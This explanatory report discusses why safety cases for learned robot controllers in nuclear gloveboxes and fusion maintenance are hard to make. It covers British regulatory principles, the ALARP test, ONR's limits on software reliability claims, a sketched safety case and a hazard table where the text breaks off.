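# Assuring autonomous robots in nuclear and fusion facilities: why safety guarantees for learned controllers are hard to obtain

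## Robots, learned controllers and safety cases in nuclear and fusion facilities

Nuclear and fusion facilities use robots for work that would expose people to radiation or to toxic and radioactive dust. Many of these robots are steered remotely by a person watching through cameras. Engineers would like software to do more of the work, and for some tasks the most promising software is a learned controller. This is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from data or trial and error how to turn sensor readings into movements, instead of following a rule written by a programmer. Before such a robot handles radioactive material, the organisation legally responsible for safety (the dutyholder) must make a documented argument, called a safety case, that the risk is acceptable. This is hard to do for a learned controller because nobody can work out its rule by reading the code, and because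 a mathematical proof about the robot's behaviour applies to a model of the robot, which may differ from the real one.

### Why these sites want robots

A glovebox is a sealed container with gloves built into its wall that let an operator handle radioactive material without touching or inhaling it. In February 2017 a worker at Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, was cleaning a corroded probe inside a glovebox when the probe pierced the glove and his hand. He had been following his employer's system of work. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2019) put his plutonium intake at about eight times the legal annual limit, and a court fined the company £380,000. A barrister told the court that a wound is by far the most dangerous way for plutonium to enter the body, because deposits stay in the tissues for life (BBC News, *Worker exposed to Sellafield plutonium had skin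 removed*).

Sellafield has hundreds of redundant gloveboxes to clean up and dispose of, some up to 60 years old, according to Construction Management's *Remote control robotic arm passes nuclear test*. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) reports that training glovebox operators is slow and expensive, that demand for them often exceeds supply, and that the backlog leads to fatigue and mistakes. Robots already do some of the site's other work. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Role of Innovation in the Nuclear Back-End* (2026) mentions a four-legged robot that enters high-hazard areas at Sellafield and crawlers that inspect pipework from up to 250 metres away.

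Fusion machines leave even less choice about using robots. In a tokamak, the most developed design, magnets hold a very hot hydrogen plasma inside a ring-shaped vessel. The reaction releases fast neutrons, which weaken the surrounding structure and make it radioactive, so a future power station will routinely have to replace large amounts of hardware where nobody can enter. *A conceptual framework for automated maintenance of nuclear fusion power plants* (Jimenez and Burroughes, 2019) cites predicted dose rates of 0.1 to 1 kilogray per hour during maintenance. At the lower rate, a person would receive about five gray in three minutes, a whole-body dose that usually kills without treatment.

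Nobody has been able to go inside the Joint European Torus (JET), a retired experimental tokamak near Oxford, for more than 30 years, according to its owner, the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA). Operators instead use MASCOT, a pair of robot arms that copies the movements of a second pair in the control room and lets them feel the forces at the grippers. UKAEA's *JET Decommissioning and Repurposing* describes a four-year phase of decommissioning that began in April 2026, in which operators are using MASCOT to remove around 3,000 tiles and components.

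This way of working uses a crew of five at the controls and about 50 full-time staff in total. Jimenez and Burroughes, who work for UKAEA, think it is ideal for an experiment whose hardware changes constantly. But a power station earns nothing while it is shut, and they conclude that remote operation by people cannot make maintenance fast enough for commercial use. UKAEA's *Robotics challenges for fusion energy* (2023) calls remote maintenance "device-defining", meaning that designers must shape the whole machine around what robots can inspect and replace. The argument for faster maintenance is persuasive, but it is an extrapolation, because no fusion power station exists yet. Jimenez and Burroughes also concede that industrial automation normally relies on long experience of the process, which fusion lacks.

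### Remote operation, automation and autonomy

In remote operation (or teleoperation) a person decides every movement and the robot carries it out at a distance. The ARGO arm, which engineers pushed into two existing gloveboxes at Sellafield and drove from outside, works like this; a government announcement, *RrOBO world first*, reports that it completed a series of precise tasks with containment intact. Software can sit between the two without taking over. In a system that Salivio (2026), in *RAICo tests digital twin robot system for nuclear work*, describes, a layer of software can alter the operator's commands before they reach the robot. (RAICo is a British robotics collaboration whose members include UKAEA and Sellafield Ltd.)

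Jimenez and Burroughes call a system automated for a given task if it can manage the task's uncertainty without human input while the task runs. An automated gripper, for example, can handle uncertainty about an object's exact position without help. The same gripper may still need a person for its next task, so a robot is automated only with respect to particular tasks. Jimenez and Burroughes call a system autonomous if it can execute a range of tasks automatically and change their order as circumstances change.

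Jimenez and Burroughes also distinguish two ways of automating. In "automation by design", engineers deal with most of the uncertainty beforehand by building in features that reduce or tolerate it. For example, widening the mouth of a hole into a funnel lets a slightly misplaced peg slide in without any sensing. Most factory robots work this way, repeating stored movements on parts that always arrive in the same position. In "automation by intelligence", the robot measures the uncertainty as it works, say by finding the peg with a camera, and responds. Regulators have precedents for automation by design, since fission reactors already rely on automatic insertion of emergency control rods. Automation by intelligence copes with more surprises but can also behave in ways nobody anticipated. Jimenez and Burroughes therefore advise fusion designers to get as far as they can by design and to add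 only the intelligence that the work demands. They would also have humans decide what maintenance to do and when, at least for the first generation of power stations.

Their scale of autonomy for fusion maintenance has five levels.

| Level | Who does what | Operators to robots |
|---|---|---|
| N1, teleoperation | People control the robot in real time | 5 to 1 |
| N2, assisted teleoperation | People control it, with software easing the mental load | 2 to 1 |
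| N3, pre-planned automation | The robot executes validated tasks while a person watches | 1 to 1 |
| N4, unsupervised automation | The robot executes validated tasks with nobody watching directly | 1 to 5 |
| N5, full autonomy | The robot executes sequences of tasks to reach a goal | 1 to 50 |

The first ratio matches JET's crew. The others roughly indicate how much the machine would have to do on its own. No fusion facility has tested the ratio in the bottom row.

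Whether a controller is learned is separate from how autonomous the robot is. A neural network may do one narrow task, such as closing a gripper, under constant human supervision, while a hand-written program may choose among dozens of tasks. In *Workshop Report*, an account of a meeting between nuclear operators, researchers and the British regulator, Luckcuck (2019) points out that methods that learn choices from data are more flexible but much less predictable than methods that require engineers to define the choices in advance.

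### How a learned controller works

A robot arm moves by feedback. Sensors measure where the arm is and what it touches, the controller computes a command from the measurements, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the result. This loop repeats many times a second. The controller is a function π that turns a measurement y into a command u = π(y). An engineer who writes π by hand might use a rule such as "push towards the target in proportion to the remaining distance", and can explain every term in it.

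Engineers predict what a command will do with a plant model, a mathematical description of the system being controlled. Control engineers call that system the "plant", and here it means the arm, its load and whatever it touches, not the power station. If x is the current state, such as the positions and speeds of the joints, and u is the command, the model predicts the next state as x′ = f(x, u).

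A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over several layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit some target. A network used as a robot controller might take in joint angles, forces and the positions of objects, and output motor commands. Training sets thousands or millions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to a design decision that an engineer could check.

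A robot can learn a task from a person's demonstration. *Teaching Robots to Handle Nuclear Waste* (2025) describes a learning method that copied both the movements and the forces of a remote operator who inserted a power plug once. The method used statistical models simpler than a neural network. The robot then repeated the job from ten different starting positions and succeeded nine times. In the failed attempt, the plug hit the power strip on the way in because nothing in the software kept the object in the gripper clear of its surroundings.

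Reinforcement learning needs no demonstration. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights to favour whatever earned more. It might receive a positive reward for putting an item in the right bin and a large negative one for touching a wall. Training takes an enormous number of attempts, many of which end in collisions, so engineers usually run them in a simulator, which is an executable model of the plant. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a University of York project that rebuilt a laboratory mock-up of a glovebox in the simulator Gazebo for this purpose. A controller trained with the wrong friction may drop objects in the real glovebox, so the safety argument also has to cover the simulator, including how accurate its physics is and how closely the simulated scene resembles the real one.

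### What tempts engineers to learn the controller

Many robot tasks do not need a learned controller. Hand-written code is adequate for moving an empty arm between two known points in open space, and it is far easier to check. Tasks that involve contact are harder. When a gripper closes on a rusty bracket or pushes a plug into a socket, a millimetre of misalignment can completely change the forces, and friction depends on surfaces that nobody has measured.

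Clutter also makes manipulation harder. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) tests a learned system for industrial robots on tasks that include sorting 10 to 15 randomly placed items and pieces of rubbish out of a cardboard box, where imprecise motions frequently end in a collision with the box walls. Flexible loads such as bags, cables and hoses change shape as the robot lifts them, so even a perfect picture of the scene is out of date once the robot touches them. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) lists picking from clutter and handling deformable objects among the hard problems of waste sorting, and proposes that robots refine their movements with data from working waste facilities.

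Long, thin robot arms can reach through the narrow ports of a fusion vessel, but they bend, and the tendons that pull their joints stretch. In *Overview of Recent Results in Research Tackling Remote Maintenance Challenges*, Skilton, Niu and colleagues describe a neural network that compensates for both effects after being trained on a detailed dynamic model of such an arm.

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) write in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that reinforcement learning suits settings where an explicit model of how the system and its environment interact is unavailable or difficult to construct. A proof about the robot's behaviour needs such a model, so it will be hardest to get in the settings where learning is most attractive.

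Engineers rarely use machine learning for every part of a robot's control system at once. The most common candidate is perception, which turns camera images into a list of objects and positions. The RAICo glovebox that Mulvana and colleagues describe, for example, builds on image-recognition networks that RAICo trained on pictures that people labelled. Planning chooses which item to pick, where to grip it and what path to follow, and motion control sends a stream of commands to the joints. An error in any of the three can lead to the same collision, though the causes differ. If a perception network mistakes a shard of glass for a cable, a motion controller that works correctly can still move the robot to the wrong place.

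### A robot arm in a glovebox

An illustrative case is a robot arm with a learned controller that sorts radioactive items inside a sealed glovebox. The task is based on *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026). Someone opens a sealed canister and empties it into the box without knowing beforehand exactly what is in it or how contaminated it is. The arm picks up each item, identifies it and puts it in the container for its category of waste. British industry is moving in this direction. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for cleaning up Britain's old nuclear sites, has committed up to £9.5 million to Auto-SAS, a project to sort and segregate radioactive waste remotely and autonomously on a working site.

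These robots use ordinary hardware. York's mock-up has a UR16e, an industrial arm that can lift 16 kilograms, with a two-finger gripper and a 3D camera on each side of the workspace. The RAICo design has wide-view cameras on the box and another at the end of the arm. With sensors for joint position and for force at the wrist, the controller has roughly enough information, provided the cameras have a clear view. Often they don't, because old gloveboxes have small or clouded windows, and Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin doubt that more cameras would solve the problem. The arm may be built into a new box or inserted into an old one through a glove port. An inserted arm sits inside a flexible sleeve, which becomes part of the containment, the physical barrier that keeps radioactive material in.

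The most serious harm is a breach of that containment. The arm's elbow or a sharp object in its gripper could tear a glove or sleeve, or break a window. A person could do the same damage, as the 2017 accident showed, but designers built these boxes with human strength in mind, and Luckcuck records the concern that a powerful arm could more easily break through by accident. A bad grip on a sharp object, which would cause only a scratch with most robots, can tear the sleeve here.

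The arm may also drop an item, which can scatter contamination around the box, or it may put an item in the wrong container. A misplaced item does no visible damage at the time, but it leaves the box under the wrong label, and whoever handles it next may take too few precautions.

A robot that stops partway through a task and cannot get out brings people back to the hazard it was meant to spare them, which may now be worse than before. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments of the Large Hadron Collider, treats recovery of the remote equipment as an essential part of design. Cutting the power is therefore only a partial solution, since someone still has to retrieve the robot and whatever it was holding.

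A glovebox is a relatively easy setting for a learned controller. Mulvana and colleagues note that its pressure, humidity and lighting are far easier to control than conditions outdoors, which limits the number of hazardous situations an analyst has to consider. The contents are harder to control. Their study assumed a high degree of control over the size and shape of objects, and the York analysis assumed that someone had disentangled the items first. Both simplifications are reasonable for early research, but they remove much of the clutter that made learning attractive.

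### Safety case, formal verification and error bound

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For the glovebox arm, it would start from a claim such as "the arm will not breach the containment", divide that into smaller claims about the box, the arm and the software, and support each with calculations, test results and inspection records. How much evidence is enough depends on the regulator and on how much harm a failure could do. Safety cases have traditionally relied little on software. Most nuclear operators at the 2019 workshop assumed by default that software would fail and based no safety claims on it.

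Testing supplies some of the evidence, but only for the cases someone tried. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model or program has a stated property in every case covered by the proof's assumptions. An engineer could in principle use it to show that the gripper never reaches the wall, for any combination of item position and starting pose.

Such a proof works on the plant model, and the real arm will not follow the model exactly. An error bound is a limit on that difference. It is often written as x′ = f(x, u) + w, where w is everything the model leaves out (friction, wear, an unexpectedly heavy item) and the bound requires the size of w never to exceed some number ε. Suppose the accumulated error over a whole movement can reach at most 5 millimetres, and the model predicts a closest approach to the window of 20 millimetres. The real gripper then stays at least 15 millimetres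 away. If a worn joint lets the true error grow to 25 millimetres, the gripper may hit the glass even though the arithmetic is correct, because the error has exceeded the assumed limit.

Every formal guarantee is conditional on its assumptions. The error bound is one of them, so the guarantee applies to the real arm only while the error stays within that bound.

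## What a safety case has to show, and to whom

Operating a nuclear installation in Britain requires a licence from the regulator, ONR, and a standard condition of every licence makes the licensee responsible for producing an adequate safety case, a responsibility it cannot pass on. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft revision of the principles that inspectors use to judge safety cases, recognises that designers, manufacturers and contractors have duties of their own but leaves the prime responsibility with the licensee. A firm that sells a sorting robot can supply evidence about its learned controller, but the licensee has to understand that evidence well enough to rely on it.

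The draft names the dutyholder as the main user of a safety case, though inspectors read it too. Directors need the case to decide whether the controls are good enough, designers need it to know what those controls must achieve, and the people at the glovebox need it to know which limits they are working to. Even a sound proof about a neural network would therefore be inadequate if only its authors could follow it. It would need an explanation, in ordinary engineering language, of what it establishes and what it assumes.

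### Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

British safety law mostly sets goals and lets the dutyholder choose the means. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators treat as the same test as ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). A dutyholder must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If a cheap plastic screen in front of the glovebox window would make a breach less likely, the operator has to fit it even if the risk is already modest, but would not have to rebuild the room for the same reduction in risk.

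*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), which John Fingleton's taskforce carried out for the Prime Minister, explains that regulators set two boundaries around this test. Above the upper boundary, a risk is normally unacceptable whatever the benefit. Below the lower one, it is "broadly acceptable", and inspectors stop pressing for improvements. For people who work with radiation, ONR's current principles, which date from 2014, put the upper boundary at the legal limit of 20 millisieverts a year and the lower one at 1 millisievert. An average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.

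For someone outside the site, the lower boundary is 0.02 millisieverts a year. Official guidance treats a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable, and in radiation protection the assumed chance of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert of dose. Dividing the acceptable risk by the risk per sievert gives this boundary, 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts.

These figures apply to people, not software. To relate them to the glovebox arm, the dutyholder has to estimate the dose a breach would cause and how often one might happen. The frequency estimate depends partly on the controller.

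Most dutyholders demonstrate ALARP by following "relevant good practice", meaning established standards and methods for controlling a given risk. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) notes that cost-benefit analysis is used only where such practice does not fit. Good practice is not law, and *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) describes a new ONR policy that allows inspectors to draw it from wider industry and from abroad. But little of it yet exists for learned controllers, so the designer of a crane with a learned controller has to argue from first principles many questions that the designer of a conventional crane can settle by citing a standard.

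ALARP also involves comparing the arm with gloved hands, a remotely operated arm and a simpler automatic arm. Manual work at the glovebox has risks too, so the comparison can favour the robot, provided the dutyholder has credible risk figures for both.

### Categories, classes and the limits on software claims

A safety case needs more rigour in some places than in others. Under ONR's principles, the dutyholder first categorises each safety function, then classifies the equipment that performs it. Category A functions play a principal role in nuclear safety, Category B functions make a significant contribution, and Category C covers the rest. Class 1 equipment is the principal means of performing a Category A function. Class 2 equipment makes a significant contribution to a Category A function or is the principal means of performing a Category B function, and Class 3 covers all other equipment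 that matters to safety.

A glovebox's safety function is to keep radioactive dust inside, and the box itself is the principal means of doing so. The learned controller's safety classification depends on what the dutyholder claims for it. Containment hardly depends on the controller if the box can withstand the hardest blow the arm can deliver. But if the safety case relies on the controller to keep the arm away from the glass, the controller needs a safety class and all the evidence that class requires.

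ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, limits what anyone may claim for software. The measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective function fails when it is called on. Without special justification, a dutyholder should claim no better than about 0.3 for a computer-based system, or roughly one failure in three demands. With full justification the best claim ONR currently considers defensible for a single system is 1 in 10,000. (ONR suggests that inspectors consider similar treatment for control systems, which run continuously, once the claim drops below about 0.3 failures a year.)

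The guide also says that if several low-integrity computer systems help to prevent the same accident, the dutyholder should claim no better than about 1 in 10 for all of them together, because one shared software fault might defeat them all. Three neural networks that vote on whether the arm is too close to the window would therefore earn little extra credit. Where a Category A function needs diverse safety systems and one of them is computer-based, ONR expects another to work without a computer.

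### The two-part justification, and why a trained network fits it badly

Engineers can estimate the reliability of a valve from the failure records of similar valves. Software does not wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes that may stay hidden until an unusual input exposes them. ONR therefore asks for two kinds of evidence for any serious claim.

Production excellence is a demonstration that the developers did good work at every stage, from the first specification to the installed system. They must follow accepted software standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. Before the finished system goes to the site, people who took no part in specifying or designing it check it against its specification. Others who had no role in making it devise a further demonstration after installation.

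The second part consists of independent confidence-building measures. A team with no connection to the suppliers examines the final software completely, preferably using different methods from the developers. It also reviews how the developers produced the software and whether their tests were adequate. The dutyholder has to compensate for any weaknesses the first part reveals, and inspectors will doubt the first part if the second finds many faults.

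This works well for a hand-written rule such as "slow down within 10 centimetres of the wall". A reviewer can find the lines of code that implement the rule, check the arithmetic and test the software on either side of the threshold. A network trained to avoid the wall has no such lines, so a reviewer could show that the code running it is free of programming errors and still not know whether the arm will hit the wall.

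ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), written by the safety consultancy Adelard, details the difficulties. Production excellence depends on accepted standards, and those for machine learning are so new that it is unclear what a developer proves by following them. Part of the specification may exist only in the training data, so the checkers have no document to check that part against. "Test every function" is a clear instruction for a controller with forty listed functions, but one that turns camera images into movements has an enormous range of possible inputs, and it can fail on an image that falls between two test images it handled correctly. The independent team's "complete" checking faces the same problem, and Adelard leaves open which tools could provide the searching analysis that ONR expects.

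The 2021 report also finds a problem unrelated to AI: ONR's guidance does not specify what each part of the justification is supposed to establish. On one reading, each part independently shows that the software is fit for use, and having both gives the dutyholder more confidence. On another, production excellence makes the main argument and the independent team challenges its weakest points. On a third, the first part shows only that the developers worked well, and the second has to show that the product is fit for use. The ambiguity has done limited damage with conventional software, where assessors have long experience to rely on. It is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to replace a code review with, for example, a mathematical proof about a network, because they need to know what the code review was meant to establish.

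Adelard nevertheless considers the principles sound and thinks the problem lies in the guidance beneath them. Much conventional practice still applies. Developers can control versions of the training data and weights, test the computer that runs the network, and freeze the weights before the robot enters service. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) assumes frozen weights almost throughout. If a controller kept learning in service, the dutyholder would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard thinks is likely to be infeasible in most cases.

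### A skeleton case for the glovebox arm

Anderson and Dennis avoid much of this difficulty by relying on the network as little as possible in the safety argument. Their example is a hypothetical robot boat, loosely based on a real prototype, that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. They set out its safety case as claims, arguments and evidence, where an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The top claim is that the robot is adequately safe for its task. They support it by covering the choice of a robot over other options, the hazard analysis, the safety requirements, the design's compliance with those requirements, how the robot will be managed in use, and compliance with standards.

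Anderson and Dennis consider the hazard of the boat colliding with the pond or its contents, which they judge would give someone a dose below 2 millisieverts. Their first method of controlling it uses whiskers around the boat that press microswitches, which cut the power to the propellers. Engineers can analyse such a simple device completely, and Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that a dutyholder could use it now.

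Their second method would let the boat steer away instead of stopping. An image-recognition network and a separate conventional sensor both check for obstacles, and if either detects one, explicit rules determine the evasive action. Because a programmer writes the rules, a tool called a model checker can explore every state they could lead to and verify that the boat always responds properly. No safety claim depends on the network, because Anderson and Dennis think nobody could yet support such a claim. In 2023 they found that even the rule-based part could not be verified well enough for use at a real site, because the available tools were academic software and those that checked the actual code could not express timing requirements.

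Adapted to the glovebox arm, the structure might look like this.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A learned arm is a justified choice | It puts people at less risk than sorting by hand, and simpler machines cannot do the job | Study of the options, with dose and injury records |
| The dutyholder knows how the arm could cause harm | Analysts studied this task in this box, including faults, maintenance and removal | Hazard analysis |
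| The arm cannot breach the containment, whatever the controller commands | Separate hardware keeps force and reach below what the box can withstand | Strength tests on windows, gloves and sleeve; tests of the hardware limits |
| The controller seldom reaches those limits | It performed well on representative items | Records of trials with non-radioactive items |
| No wrongly sorted item leaves unnoticed | A separate instrument measures every full container | Calibration data and known error rates |
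| People can recover a stopped arm safely | The design allows retrieval with an item still in the gripper | Rehearsals on a mock-up |
| Staff will keep the arm within its limits | Rules, training and maintenance follow from the case | Operating instructions and inspection schedules |

The containment claim here does not depend on the network, and the claim below it depends on the network only modestly. Anderson and Dennis need a similar claim for their boat, because a guard that trips too often wears out and tempts operators to ignore or disable it.

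The containment claim is harder to support for an arm than for a boat. The boat has no reason to touch anything, so any pressure on its whiskers is a fault. The arm has to touch things to do its work, and its force limit has to be high enough for it to lift the heaviest item. At that force, it could push a shard of metal through a glove. The claim that containment holds "whatever the controller commands" may therefore be defensible for a thick window but wrong for a glove or sleeve. In that case, the dutyholder has to remove the gloves, shield them or make a safety claim about the controller.

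The dose estimate does not apply to a glovebox either. Anderson and Dennis think the same approach would work for doses up to 20 millisieverts, the annual limit for workers. The glovebox wound at Sellafield in 2017 gave one worker a dose far above that limit. A torn glove would be more likely to expose people through the air, and the operator would have to calculate the dose from the contents of its own glovebox. The pond case is also only a framework, with placeholders for the documents a real site would have. ONR and Sellafield Ltd commented on it, but neither has approved a robot based on it.

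### Matching the evidence to the risk

In September 2024, ONR and its Canadian and American counterparts published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It offers principles for developers and regulators but creates no new legal duties. It also sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would matter to safety and by how autonomous the system is. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, builds on this scheme.

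Adelard rates the risk from autonomy as low for systems that only inform or advise people, medium for those with limited control and high for those that are fully autonomous. These ratings are relative, since even an advisory system could do great harm if it gave bad advice about a critical decision. Adelard recommends that the industry develop and try out its methods on systems with up to limited control before it attempts full autonomy.

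A second grading combines the consequence of a failure with the chance of noticing it.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failure undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

Adelard counts a failure as detectable if conventional monitors or human supervisors would easily notice it when it happens or soon afterwards. An undetectable failure may be one that looks plausible but is wrong. People would immediately notice the glovebox arm colliding with the window, but an item it puts in the wrong bin looks just like one in the right bin. The grading is less helpful for a punctured glove, because a puncture noticed soon afterwards counts as detectable even though contamination has already escaped. For containment, the failure has to be detected in time to prevent the harm.

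Adelard also left the frequency of failures out of the table, because it may be very difficult to estimate how likely a network is to receive an input unlike its training data. Risk ordinarily means consequence combined with likelihood, so the table can help to set priorities but cannot show that a risk is ALARP.

Adelard then describes four kinds of deployment, in the order it would like the industry to attempt them. The first kind, such as software that predicts when the arm's gearbox will need a service, has little or no direct effect on safety. The dutyholder still has to show that its failures cannot interfere with anything important. In the second, AI performs a safety-related task inside hard limits, and conventional monitors can catch most of its mistakes. In the third, conventional equipment cannot fully monitor the AI, but the consequences of failure are tolerable, for instance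 because the system has a safe state to fall back on. In the fourth, a failure would significantly affect safety, and the dutyholder has to justify using AI at all. Adelard expects this to favour simpler models that people can explain, with effective human supervision, and accepts that AI may not be feasible for some critical uses.

The same arm with the same network could belong to the second kind in a strong new box with no gloves, and to the fourth in a sixty-year-old box with fragile gloves. Spending money on the box may therefore strengthen the safety case more than spending it on analysing the network.

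Adelard first drew up this route in 2021, and it now has three phases: one to two years of identifying gaps, a period in which the first low-integrity systems are accepted, and a longer period for more complex and critical uses. In March 2026 Adelard judged that the British nuclear industry was "still in the early stages of Phase 1". Regulators have also worked through trial AI applications with industry in a "sandbox", an exercise outside formal regulation. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* states that the results are not a formal regulatory position, so a dutyholder cannot cite them as a precedent.

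International standards do not fill the gap. The usual starting points are IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, and related nuclear standards. For AI, the main addition is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. It divides AI technology into three classes: those that existing safety standards can cover, those that need extra measures, and those for which no adequate methods are known. It is a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements, so nobody can comply with it in the usual sense. The standards bodies planned a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with requirements that a developer could claim to meet. Carmakers have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800. In March 2026, Adelard judged that AI standards were not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessment and advised the industry to discourage premature ones.

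The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) general safety requirements influence a British robot's safety case because ONR checks its own principles against them. The IAEA's 2022 survey of AI's opportunities and challenges across nuclear science has less influence because it is not a safety standard.

### Fusion facilities answer to different regulators

A fusion machine has no chain reaction that could run away. Its main radiological hazards are tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the dust and metal that neutrons have made radioactive. Britain and the United States have therefore both decided to regulate fusion machines more lightly than fission reactors.

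In Britain, the Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion energy facilities from nuclear site licensing. The Health and Safety Executive regulates their safety, and in England the Environment Agency regulates their discharges and waste. The licence condition requiring a safety case and ONR's principles therefore don't apply, though the 1974 Act and the regulations on ionising radiation still do. An arm that sorted tritium-contaminated tiles at a fusion site would have to meet the same ALARP test as the arm at Sellafield, but under a different regulator, which has not stated that it expects the two-part justification. An operator might still choose to follow ONR's approach, since the engineering problem is the same.

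The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 2023 to license fusion machines under its rules for by-product material, which already cover radioactive sources in industry and medicine. Congress wrote this approach into law in 2024. Most states issue such licences themselves by agreement with the Commission. An applicant must show that its equipment, procedures and staff are adequate to protect health. An applicant that holds large quantities of radioactive material must also either show that a release would give nobody off site more than 10 millisieverts or prepare an emergency plan. American rules also require licensees to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, but do not require a British-style safety case.

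France regulates ITER, the international tokamak being built in the south of the country, much more strictly. French law classes it as a "basic nuclear installation", the same category as a power reactor. The ITER Organization had to submit a preliminary safety report before the government authorised the facility in 2012. The regulator, since 2025 the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection, can halt work at agreed points. In January 2022 its predecessor declined to let ITER begin the irreversible welding of the vacuum vessel. A learned controller for ITER's maintenance robots would have to fit into the safety demonstration for the whole installation.

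### Have safety cases outgrown the risk?

Fingleton's taskforce, which did not cover fusion, concluded in November 2025 that British safety cases had become too long, complex and technical for their users to see what mattered. It blamed several habits that reinforce one another: dutyholders over-engineer their solutions to avoid being challenged, rarely dispute an inspector's demands, and pay consultants who have little reason to keep things simple. Standards of good practice then only get stricter. For example, the 2006 edition of ONR's principles lowered dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

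In one case the review describes, some inspectors challenged the fuel-handling arrangements of an established reactor design by citing a lifting limit from Sizewell B, a very different reactor. One proposed alternative needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much time and money had been spent. Fingleton also found the industry slow to adopt AI and autonomous robots, and "actively resistant" in some areas of technology. One dutyholder had rejected a cheaper construction method because it assumed the regulator would object, but the regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked it about the method.

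The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). Wangmo reports that a think tank found significant progress on only ten by the end of September. ONR has acted on the recommendations about safety cases. Its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced new guidance intended to make safety cases a practical tool for dutyholders again, and its revised assessment principles have a similar aim. ONR (2026) proposes to raise the dose below which inspectors stop seeking improvements from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year for people off site, and from 0.1 to 0.5 for employees on site who do not work with radiation.

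Consultation on the revised principles closed on 18 September. ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target for the final version, which ONR had not announced in the first days of that month. The draft's chapter on safety cases covers AI as a writing tool, and requires owners to check what it produces and tell readers where it has substantially influenced the content or analysis. For control software, ONR's summary of the changes describes updating the term "computer-based" safety systems to "programmable" safety systems, and mentions programmable chips but not machine learning.

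There is still a good case for caution. Fingleton acknowledges the industry's excellent safety record and says the review is not meant to weaken safety. The taskforce's most detailed evidence of excessive caution concerns very small doses in normal operation, which can be measured and where further reductions bring almost no benefit. Nobody can reliably estimate how often a learned controller will fail, and raising a dose threshold or shortening a document does not supply the missing evidence.

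A safety case that relies on force limiters and container measurements also relies on people to maintain and test them for years, and that part of the argument needs care too. In October 2026, ONR's chief inspector reported that the industry was operating safely but that its performance "remained variable", with shortfalls in industrial safety at Sellafield among the examples (nuclear-news, *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership*, 2026).

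For the glovebox arm, the two positions conflict less than they seem to. A dutyholder that can show the box will survive anything the arm does should be able to write a short case, and an inspector who demanded a full account of the network would make the mistake Fingleton describes. But if the dutyholder relies on the network to protect a glove, it is asking for something without precedent, so the inspector has good reason to ask for more. ONR's draft suggests that inspectors advise early discussion when a dutyholder plans an approach that differs substantially from the principles, which would at least avoid the silence the taskforce found over construction methods.

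## Finding the hazards and setting the requirements

Before a dutyholder can decide how much to claim for a learned controller, it has to know how the arm could hurt someone and which of those ways involve the controller. Engineers find this out through hazard analysis, a structured search for what could go wrong. They then write requirements, which state what the system must or must not do to control each hazard. A test or proof can show that the arm meets a requirement, but it will not reveal that a requirement is missing.

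### Hazard analysis in the AID project

The University of York's project on a reinforcement-learning glovebox arm, AID (Assuring the safe use of AI-enabled autonomy in nuclear Decommissioning), began in 2024 with funding from RAICo. Once the mock-up was ready, the researchers carried out a functional failure analysis. Analysts using this method list the system's functions and ask what would happen if it failed to perform each one, performed it when it should not, or performed it incorrectly. They record the effect and severity class of each failure. For the sorting arm, part of the analysis might look like this.

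| Function | Not performed | Performed when unwanted | Performed incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip an item | Work stops | Gripper closes on a glove | Gripper crushes a corroded can |
| Carry the item | Arm stops with the item in its grip | Arm moves while someone is using the gloves | Item hits the window |
| Release the item | Item stays in the gripper | Item falls and scatters dust | Item lands in the wrong container |

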